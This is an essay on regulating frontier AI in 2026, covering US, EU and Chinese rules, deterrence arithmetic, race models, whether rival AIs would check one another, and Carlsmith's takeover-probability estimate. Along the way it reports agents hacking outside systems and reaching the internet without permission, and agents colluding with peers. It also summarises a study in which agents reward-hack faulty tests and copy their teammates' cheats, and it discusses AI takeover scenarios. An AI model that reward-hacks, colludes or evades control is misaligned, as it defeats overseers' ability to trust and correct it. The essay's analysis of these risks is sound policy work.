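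Federal officials have tried to override state AI laws for more than a year, but Congress has not passed a statute that does so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill. That December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denying some broadband funds to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace some state laws.

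Pressure may weaken state AI laws even without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November version would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

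### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act has the strongest penalties of the laws now in force. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends. They must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed but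 Meta did not, gives more detail and lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

The Commission can demand access to a model, require its developer to reduce the model's risks, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But most of the developer's duties depend on it placing the model on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, and a model that a company uses only for its own research, as with the prototype behind most of the July attack, probably falls outside the rules altogether.

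China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, have a similar gap. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China. Officials can prevent a release, because services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. A national framework from 2025 discusses loss of control but isn't binding.

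| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Could an official use it to stop training or internal use? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | None |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | Probably not, if the company never markets the model | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
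| China's 2023 rules | In force | No, only public services | Depends on other Chinese laws |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Proposed | Yes, if catastrophe is imminent | $10 million per violation per day |

### When does a penalty deter?

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the expected fine for breaking it is greater than the gain. This means *pF* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain from skipping a safeguard.

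Suppose a company would earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safeguard and releasing its model sooner, and a regulator has a 20 per cent chance of noticing. A fine of $1 million would cost the company $200,000 on average, so it would still expect to gain $499.8 million by skipping the safeguard. If the fine were $3 billion, the average cost would be $600 million, and the company would expect to lose $100 million.

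| Fine | Average cost at 20% detection | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.2 million | Impossible |
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | 33% |
| $3 billion | $600 million | 17% |

The first fine is California's maximum for one violation, and the second is the EU's maximum for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. More inspectors can't make up for a very small fine, because a company certain to be caught would still pay $1 million to gain $500 million. Better detection does help when the fine is large. Five independent checks, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, would catch the company 67 per cent of the time, and a fine of about $750 million would then be enough to deter it. Outside audits and confidential reports from employees can therefore deter a company as much as a higher fine would.

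Fines can also help companies trust each other. In the first invented game about two rival companies, a company gained 2 by skipping the safeguard if its rival kept it, and 4.5 if its rival skipped it too. An average penalty between those figures would turn the game into a Stag Hunt, in which each company keeps the safeguard if it expects the other to. A penalty above 4.5 would make keeping the safeguard the best choice whatever the rival did. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" hoped government would give them roughly this kind of reason to believe that others would slow down too.

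The calculation is less useful in the situations that matter most here. A fine, like a lawsuit, is no use after a permanent loss of control, so it has to punish a company for lacking a safeguard. A company that expects to win the whole market may also expect to gain much more than $500 million. If the gain were $100 billion and the chance of detection were 20 per cent, the fine would have to be $500 billion, more than most companies could pay. An order to stop is more useful in such cases because it takes away the company's head start.

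Penalties also do little to prevent honest mistakes. The OpenAI staff who let the June test continue didn't think they were taking a serious risk, so the threat of a fine might not have stopped them. A specific rule, such as one requiring them to suspend a test whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission, would have left less to their judgment.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

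*To regulate or not*, the 2019 paper by The Anh Han and colleagues, warns against assuming that more regulation is always better. In the race it models, careless developers are faster but risk losing everything, and developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. A rule is useful only if the strategy that spreads differs from the one that would be best for the developers as a group.

In a short race the final prize matters far more than income along the way. Suppose that careless developers are *s* times as fast. Two careful developers each win half the prize on average. Two careless ones finish *s* times as quickly but may lose what they win. A careless developer always beats a careful one, which gets nothing. From these payoffs it follows that:

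- care is better for the group when the chance of losing everything is above 1 − 1/*s*;
- care spreads without help only when that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are 33 and 78 per cent. The table shows each developer's average reward over the time a careful race takes, where the whole prize equals 1.

| Chance that a careless developer loses everything | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | Strategy that spreads | Would a rule requiring care help? |
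|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 against 0 | Careless | No, it slows a worthwhile gamble |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.75 against 0 | Careless | Yes |
| 85% | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.23 against 0 | Careful | No, developers are careful anyway |

In a long race, income along the way matters more, and a careless developer that gets caught loses some of it. Han and colleagues found that under some conditions developers could then become too careful, and would be better off if encouraged to take risks. A regulator who didn't know how long the race would last might therefore discourage risk-taking when they should encourage it, or the reverse.

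The result is a good reason not to impose strict rules on every kind of AI. It is a weaker objection to rules against loss of control, because the model's measure of success is what the developers earn. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which one developer's failure hurts the others in the race. The results were similar, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. In the first row of the table, carelessness raises each developer's reward from 0.5 to 0.6. If failures did enough harm to everyone else to outweigh that small gain, a rule would help there too.

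### The case for letting companies regulate themselves

When asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The administration has stronger arguments. Companies know their own systems and can change a safeguard within days, while a law may lock in a measure that turns out to be useless. The accord's first deadlines also fall about three months after the signing, whereas New York's law will not apply until a year after Hochul first signed it. And because the main American developers all signed at once, none of them has to take precautions alone.

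At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument that "safety is how trust is earned". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord leaves room for later laws and that Amodei called it only "a start". The accord is a valuable first step, especially if the auditors' findings help legislators decide what to require.

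Self-regulation is weakest when safety puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because of what it thought its rivals might do, and nothing in the accord would stop a signatory from doing the same. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of shareholders' profits. On the day of the signing, Basu adds, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord requires an internal team that can give such warnings, but under it only the company's own board could make executives act on them.

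The companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards may also cause legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies would have less need to coordinate if a law required the same precautions of everyone.

### Would strict rules hand the lead to China?

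Before the White House meeting, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, argued that if Congress moved to "hyper-regulate" AI, "we'll lose the race to China" (The New Indian Express, *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*). If he is right, American rules could make the world less safe, because the most capable models would come from developers those rules don't reach.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that giving up safety rules to stay ahead in AI, a policy Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", can't deliver the lasting lead, faster innovation and national security it promises. A lead doesn't last because AI is software and spreads quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Clear rules can speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty about what is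 legal and who is liable. National security suffers if each country rushes to build systems that can spread weapons knowledge or escape control. If every country follows this policy, they all give up protection without gaining a lasting advantage.

Abiri's first point also supports the other side. If the lead is small, even a short delay could erase it, but the risk depends on the rule. A 45-day review would use up a quarter of a six-month lead if the company did nothing else during it, but much less if the company continued its research. Monitoring agents or disconnecting test machines from the internet would cause even less delay. Johnson's objection applies much more strongly to a long pause in one country alone.

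A country also gains nothing by being first to build an AI it can't control, though it might gain a great deal if the AI is safe. So the objection is strongest for people who think loss of control is very unlikely, and Abiri's third point is persuasive mainly to those who already take the danger seriously.

The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it trained the model, so moving abroad would not free a developer from them. But American rules could not make a Chinese company careful, and Warner wants the United States to work with China and other countries on safety. Warner has also suggested British safety protocols as a template for American ones, and thinks Chinese programmes could serve as another, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

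### Incumbents, outdated rules and software

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones can. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, argued in December that inconsistent state rules could be especially costly for smaller businesses. Legislators have tried to avoid overburdening smaller companies by exempting them from the heaviest duties. In California, frontier developers with revenue below $500 million face a less strict transparency requirement, according to the California Assembly. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

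These exemptions protect competition, but a well-funded newcomer could train a dangerous model before it had enough revenue to lose its exemption. A developer's small size does not make a misaligned model any safer. Tying the strictest duties to what a model can do would close this gap, but it would also put more of the burden on newcomers.

Laws also become outdated quickly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a proposal to stop states from responding to new risks for that long. California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold without a new law, so that fewer models would count, but not lower it. Officials would need to lower it if better methods made it possible to train equally dangerous models with less computation. An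 earlier bill of Warner's avoids this problem by defining frontier models by their abilities, according to King & Spalding, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

The last objection, that nobody can enforce rules on software because anyone can copy it, is mostly true of finished models whose weights are public. It is much less true of training a frontier model, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a company with offices that inspectors can visit. Chip controls are imperfect. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Commerce Department had to deal with a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres abroad. But a regulator can inspect the few American companies that train the most capable models without finding every chip in the world.

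Inspectors can check whether a test machine has an internet connection or whether someone reads the monitoring alerts, but they can't reliably check whether a model is aligned, because developers can't either. An official who had to approve each model as safe would have to refuse nearly all of them or accept weak evidence. The FRONTIER Act would make that judgement even harder, because under it a risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer that expects to cure diseases and transform the economy could use that test to justify a great deal of risk. Rules can make developers use the precautions they already have, which would have helped in July. If those precautions aren't enough for a much more capable AI, only a rule that stopped developers from building it would prevent the danger, and no government has adopted one.

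## Could competition and existing institutions restrain AI instead?

Some critics think governments don't need to stop developers from building very capable AI, because rival companies, wary customers, and the institutions that slow the spread of any new technology will restrain it. If they are right, the argument that AI could overpower humans includes the ways competition makes AI less safe but omits the protection it provides.

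### The case for several developers

A misaligned AI would have the best chance of taking control if nothing else could match it. If several companies have models of similar ability, the other models could help people notice and resist attacks by a misaligned one. Tarsney's theorems partly support this view, since agents have less reason to seek power when nobody can hope for near-absolute power. Customers could also leave a developer whose AI misbehaved. Competition would also prevent any one company's leaders from using AI to dominate everyone else, a danger close to the one that worries LeCun most.

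So far, no developer has stayed in the lead for long. The top-scoring developer on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis has changed 28 times since early 2023, according to Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, and the gap between the leaders has shrunk. But the index covers only public models, so a company could have a larger lead with models it hasn't released. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate progress and that others will struggle to catch up. Two companies can still check each other, but power would remain concentrated.

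Competition might also restrain AI for economic reasons. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, opposes using fears about AI to entrench the leading American companies. According to a detailed account in Shorouk News' *باحث بريطاني*, Krasodomski thinks that competition to offer better and more reliable AI is essential to safety in the near term. Competition might also slow development, because a company has less reason to spend heavily on training a model that rivals will soon match. If a model costs $10 billion to train and earns an extra $1 billion for every month it leads the market, a lead of a year would repay the cost but a lead of six months would not. Companies may still race at a loss, however, as they do in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

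Grace imagines an economy full of AI systems with different jobs, such as making films, directing traffic or trying to win an election for the Democrats. None of them has much power alone, because most human power comes from access to what a whole society knows and owns. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with a scientist as brilliant as John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person would likewise be far weaker than society, and it might have no property, legal rights or allies. Employers who couldn't tell what its goals were would have a reason to give important work to people with simpler AI tools.

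This is a good reason to doubt that a single, slightly superhuman AI could take over. It is less reassuring about large groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, and Grace makes an exception for an AI as large as a society. Distrust also hasn't kept AI out of important work, such as writing most of Anthropic's code.

### Would rival AIs resist a misaligned one or join it?

Rival AIs protect people best if they fail independently. Suppose five companies' models all watch for attacks, and each misses one attack in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will miss only one attack in 3,125. But if one attack in ten exploits a weakness they all share, at least one in ten will get past all five. Shared weaknesses are likely, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Gray Swan found cheating in models from several companies, though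 at very different rates.

Rival AIs might also cooperate with each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were inclined to help their peers. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how cheating spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer the test expected, but the instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they could not complete. In teams, agents could also read their teammates' submitted code, usually with a label showing whether an automated check had accepted it.

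These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A cheat with no label | 76% |
| A cheat with no label, and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
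| A cheat with no label, and two warnings | 3% |

Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time after they saw a teammate get away with it. They often cited the label in their reasoning, so it seems to have worked partly as permission. They also learned from the cheat a method that worked, which may be why many copied it even after a reviewer rejected it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

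When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But warnings were much less effective once the automated check had accepted a cheat, and 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning.

Vaid tested AIs that were teammates, and most of the experiments used copies of a single model working from a shared record on the same kind of task. A rival company's AI would have different instructions, and its owner might profit from exposing the misbehaviour. The study is strong evidence that copies of one model can corrupt each other, which matters for a developer that runs thousands of them, but only indirect evidence about what a Google model would do if it discovered an Anthropic model breaking out.

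An accepted cheat also led to more cheating in the four other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two small open models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Having several developers is safer if at least one builds a model like that. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so nobody can assume that the same company's models will always be the more honest ones.

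The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though the same model copied cheats when it was a worker. This is the study's most encouraging result for people who want AI systems to check each other. Assigning a model to review may therefore matter more than which company it comes from, and a developer without rivals could also assign one of its models to review. A reviewer from another company would add some protection against faults that the developer's own models share.

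Even an honest and capable rival might not be able to stop an attack, because an attacker may need to break into only one of the many important systems a defender has to protect. If a country has 1,000 such systems and each has an independent 99.9 per cent chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is 63 per cent. Defence can also be easy, such as when a developer disconnects a test machine from the internet. The balance will vary with the kind of attack, so defenders are not guaranteed to win even if their AI systems are roughly equal to the attackers'.

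Having more developers also raises the chance that one of them builds a dangerous system. If each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent. The others would have to stop about four in five of these systems to bring the risk back to the 2 per cent that a single developer would pose, and a larger share if racing made each developer less careful. No experiment has measured how often rivals would succeed, and the case for competition as a protection depends heavily on that number.

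### Would a single project be safer?

If rivalry makes developers careless, governments could merge them into a single project. This would end the race among the merged companies and leave fewer places for spies or an escaping AI to exploit. In Gan's model, even reducing the number of competing companies makes a catastrophe less likely.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, considered a merger of the Western developers, which would probably need a lot of government involvement. They were unsure how it would affect the race with China, because a faster American project might widen its lead enough to ease off, or it might prompt China to speed up. A merger could also reduce innovation. They found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power.

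That danger doesn't depend on misalignment. An AI that perfectly obeyed the head of the only project would give that person abilities nobody else had. Today, a leader who wants to seize power has to persuade soldiers, officials and engineers to help, and some refuse. Obedient AI could do much of their work. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme case in which, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

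As early as 2021, *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, argued that pursuing autonomous systems that outperform humans tends to concentrate power, resources and decision-making in an engineering elite. It favored AI designed to support human creativity and cooperation. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos only to selected users, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that managing risk this way could consolidate power over AI.

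Some arrangements fall between a merger and unrestricted competition. For example, one closely monitored project could carry out the most expensive stage of training but be barred from selling anything, while companies competed to turn its models into products. This would end the race to train the largest model without giving one company the whole market. It would work only if someone could enforce the ban on a project that had the best AI in the world.

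A merger would therefore reduce one danger but increase another, and it would not solve alignment. Hadshar and Davidson recommend working on safeguards that would help regardless of the number of projects. This seems sensible because no one knows much about how large either danger is. Outside inspection is one such safeguard, because it can reveal both a misaligned AI and a leader misusing an obedient one.

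### Can institutions slow AI down?

A company can release a model to millions of people in a day, but a hospital may take years to change how it treats patients. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a broad theory on this difference in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human control. They distinguish between inventing new methods, turning them into useful applications, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each process runs at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades.

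Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to remain in control even when AI is far more advanced than it was in 2025, and they predict that controlling AI will make up a growing share of human work. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They also argue that drastic measures to prevent it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The main harms would then be familiar ones, such as inequality, and concentrating control of AI could aggravate them.

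In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. For example, AI may well speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials would still take years. They want to find out whether trials can safely be made faster, and they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform.

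The title refers to a chart whose axes are how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues place many AI chief executives at one corner because these executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. They observe that some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Kapoor and colleagues take both the potential and the obstacles seriously, and think too few people do.

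Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff reject this view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be capable enough to make the supposed limits irrelevant.

The objection is strongest for AI that a developer uses internally. A company that finishes training a model can use it for AI research the same day. It doesn't have to wait for a clinical trial, a regulator or a cautious customer, and its staff already know how to use such models. The remaining obstacles are mainly research bottlenecks, and METR saw no sign that Anthropic was close to a serious one. An AI could therefore become much more capable inside a company while hospitals and schools were still learning to use earlier models.

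Kapoor and colleagues have a partial answer. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, where it has advanced rapidly, and its performance on open-ended ones. They had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that those agents couldn't replace researchers. But an assistant can speed up research without being able to do it alone, so the result is compatible with METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly as models improve.

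Slow institutions probably offer more protection against later stages of a takeover than earlier ones. An AI trying to control factories, armies or power stations would have to deal with organisations that change slowly and employ people who can refuse. It would meet much less resistance while hiding on its developer's computers. Slow institutions can also be slow to defend themselves. A hospital that takes two years to approve an AI tool may take just as long to replace software that an AI can break into.

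Grace points out that the usual argument for AI takeover would apply to corporations too, with small changes. Corporations pursue aims that differ from everyone else's, can do things that no individual can, and seek power. They cause real harm, but few people expect them to end human control of the future. However, corporations consist of people, who can resign, refuse an order or report a crime. Institutions designed to restrain companies may depend on this kind of dissent, which AI agents have not yet shown reliably. In July, none of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied warned a human about the attack.

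Kapoor and colleagues want many kinds of defence and consider resilience the most neglected. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. Hospitals could keep systems that work without AI, and companies could replace stolen passwords within minutes. These measures don't require anyone to know whether a model is aligned. They also help against human criminals, so they would be valuable even if fears of a takeover proved groundless. But a society can recover only if people keep enough control to carry out repairs, so resilience is a better defence against incidents like the July attack than against an AI that could anticipate the recovery and block it.

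### Do the warnings serve the companies that issue them?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", the essay behind much of that month's debate. It called for independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, regulation, and coordination among companies under an antitrust exemption. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, Shorouk News reports.

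The suspicion has a respectable basis in economics. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points to an answer from the economist George Stigler, who argued some fifty years earlier that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A limit on the speed of AI development would suit a company that was already ahead, and rules can favour incumbents in other ways too.

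The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that the proposed evaluators may not be independent. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These ties are a good reason to want evaluators that the industry neither pays nor chooses, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

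Both sides can cite Anthropic's conduct. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One concerns a draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions, including the delay of Mythos and the refusal to sell to companies based in China. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a column hostile to the company, quotes his 30 November post announcing that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei's latest proposals would also let the government block developers' internal training, including Anthropic's.

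The September warning was risky for a company about to sell shares, which suggests that the company was not thinking only of its share price. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that the banks handling the sale might postpone it or lower the valuation. Altman said that OpenAI would no longer list its shares in 2026 because of the safety concerns, though it was already unlikely to be ready by then.

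Companies can also profit from playing danger down, so anyone who discounts their warnings as self-interested should discount their reassurances too. Calvin's list mentions a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of its models hacking outsiders were best understood as resulting from misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter.

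A speaker's motive affects how much a warning counts as evidence, but not whether the warning is true. Suppose a company whose business benefits from warnings would issue one 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the danger was 50 per cent likely should then raise their estimate only to 60 per cent after hearing the warning. If it came instead from an employee who would lose money by speaking out, and who would do so 30 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 10 per cent of the time if it weren't, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent. Coxon, who gave up unvested shares, is closer to the second case, though sincere people can still be wrong.

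Some of the warnings come from people who don't sell AI. After an incident in which AI targeted users of the code-hosting site GitHub, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting (Fortune, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks of self-improving AI and the difficulty of controlling it. The records of the July attack, which outside investigators examined, are evidence regardless of what Amodei hopes to gain.

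The better objections address the companies' predictions. Shorouk News reports that the founder of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre dismissed the idea that an AI could disable the whole internet within a year, calling it a thought experiment presented as if evidence supported it. This is a fair criticism of that forecast, and it would be just as fair if Amodei had no financial interest in the matter.

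A real danger can still serve as an excuse for a bad law, so motives matter more when companies propose a remedy. Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, makes this distinction in The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*. Ramos suspects that the proposals may be an attempt to head off government regulation, but supports a pause and wants governments to use it to build public oversight. Krasodomski similarly wants evaluators from outside Silicon Valley and suggests the AI Security Institute. In December, Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urged Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against loss of control, backed by the United States and China.

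## How probable is the outcome?

Some people who warn about AI also estimate the probability of a disaster. A single number is hard to assess, so *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the outcome into six premises and gives each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all six premises are true, provided that each is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. For example, if there is a 50 per cent chance of rain, and an 80 per cent chance that rain would stop a match, the chance that rain stops the match is 40 per cent.

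Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, though people might survive it. In the table, "advanced AI" means a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. The system must also make and carry out plans, and understand what it could achieve by gaining power over people.

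| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Advanced AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some advanced AI seeks power and does more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
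| AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent and would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, without breaking it down by premise.

He gave only a 40 per cent chance that alignment would be difficult, because an AI can be safe without perfect goals if it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. Training it strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. He also thought that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of disempowering everyone.

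The first two figures now look too low. Developers already sell agents that plan over many steps, and they compete fiercely to build better ones. If both premises were certain and nothing else changed, the overall probability would be 9.9 per cent. But the other figures would probably change too. Carlsmith's 40 per cent allowed for up to 50 years of progress on alignment, and AI that arrives decades before 2070 leaves much less time for it.

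### How competition and weak rules affect the result

Competition and regulation affect the three middle figures, from the difficulty of alignment to disempowerment. A company under competitive pressure may use a model whose safety is in doubt, while liability and regulation make doing so less attractive. Carlsmith expected the less responsible developers to take the risk and others to follow for fear of being left behind. Competition can also make recovery harder, because people who limit themselves to safer AI may have weaker tools for fighting a misaligned one.

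The second and third rows below are invented illustrations. They keep Carlsmith's other three figures.

| | Alignment is much harder | AI does $1 trillion of damage | AI disempowers humanity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's figures | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5.1% |
| Careful developers and strong rules | 30% | 40% | 25% | 1.5% |
| A close race and weak rules | 50% | 80% | 55% | 10.9% |

Each figure is within 25 percentage points of Carlsmith's, yet the risk is about seven times as high in a close race as with careful developers. The probability of advanced AI is the same in both rows, so it doesn't affect this ratio.

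Carlsmith's figures already assume a good deal of competition, so they have more room to fall than to rise. If $1 trillion of damage became certain and the other figures stayed the same, the overall probability would rise only from 5.1 to 7.9 per cent. If strong rules instead cut the chance of that damage to 10 per cent, the overall probability would fall to 0.8 per cent.

### Can multiplying premises mislead?

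Multiplying the probabilities of enough premises can make almost anything look unlikely. Someone who gives each of ten premises an 80 per cent chance ends up with 11 per cent, and people are often reluctant to go much higher than 80 per cent on questions about the future. Carlsmith notes that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The match is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew his first answer and was trying to be consistent. Using fewer premises can mislead too, since a question like "Will AI take over?" makes it easy to overlook how many things would have to happen first.

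A more serious difficulty is that the premises may share causes. Suppose developers are equally likely to be careless or careful. Three things must go wrong for a disaster, and each has a 70 per cent chance of doing so if developers are careless and a 10 per cent chance if they are careful. Each has a 40 per cent chance overall, so multiplying these chances gives 6.4 per cent. The true figure is 17.2 per cent, because once one thing has gone wrong, developers are probably careless and the next failure is more likely.

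Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, since each figure assumes that the earlier premises are true. In practice, it is hard to fully imagine a world in which companies have strong incentives to build advanced AI, alignment has proved difficult and AI has already done $1 trillion of damage. People who don't fully imagine it will probably give the last steps too low a probability. They might overlook a shared cause such as competition, which affects several premises at once.

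Small errors also add up. The corrected result would be 1.6 per cent if all six of Carlsmith's figures were 10 percentage points too high, and 12.7 per cent if they were all 10 points too low (with the last capped at 100 per cent). When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. His central estimate also varied between 1 and 10 per cent, depending on his mood and what he was thinking about.

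The result also leaves out some routes to the same outcome. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system, even one that didn't look attractive to use. Carlsmith therefore treats his calculation as a lower bound, given his figures. But he also suspects that his estimate may be too high, because the scenario seems to him a very specific way for the future to go, and because most of the people he discusses it with are friends and colleagues who were already worried about AI.

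### What would have to go right?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

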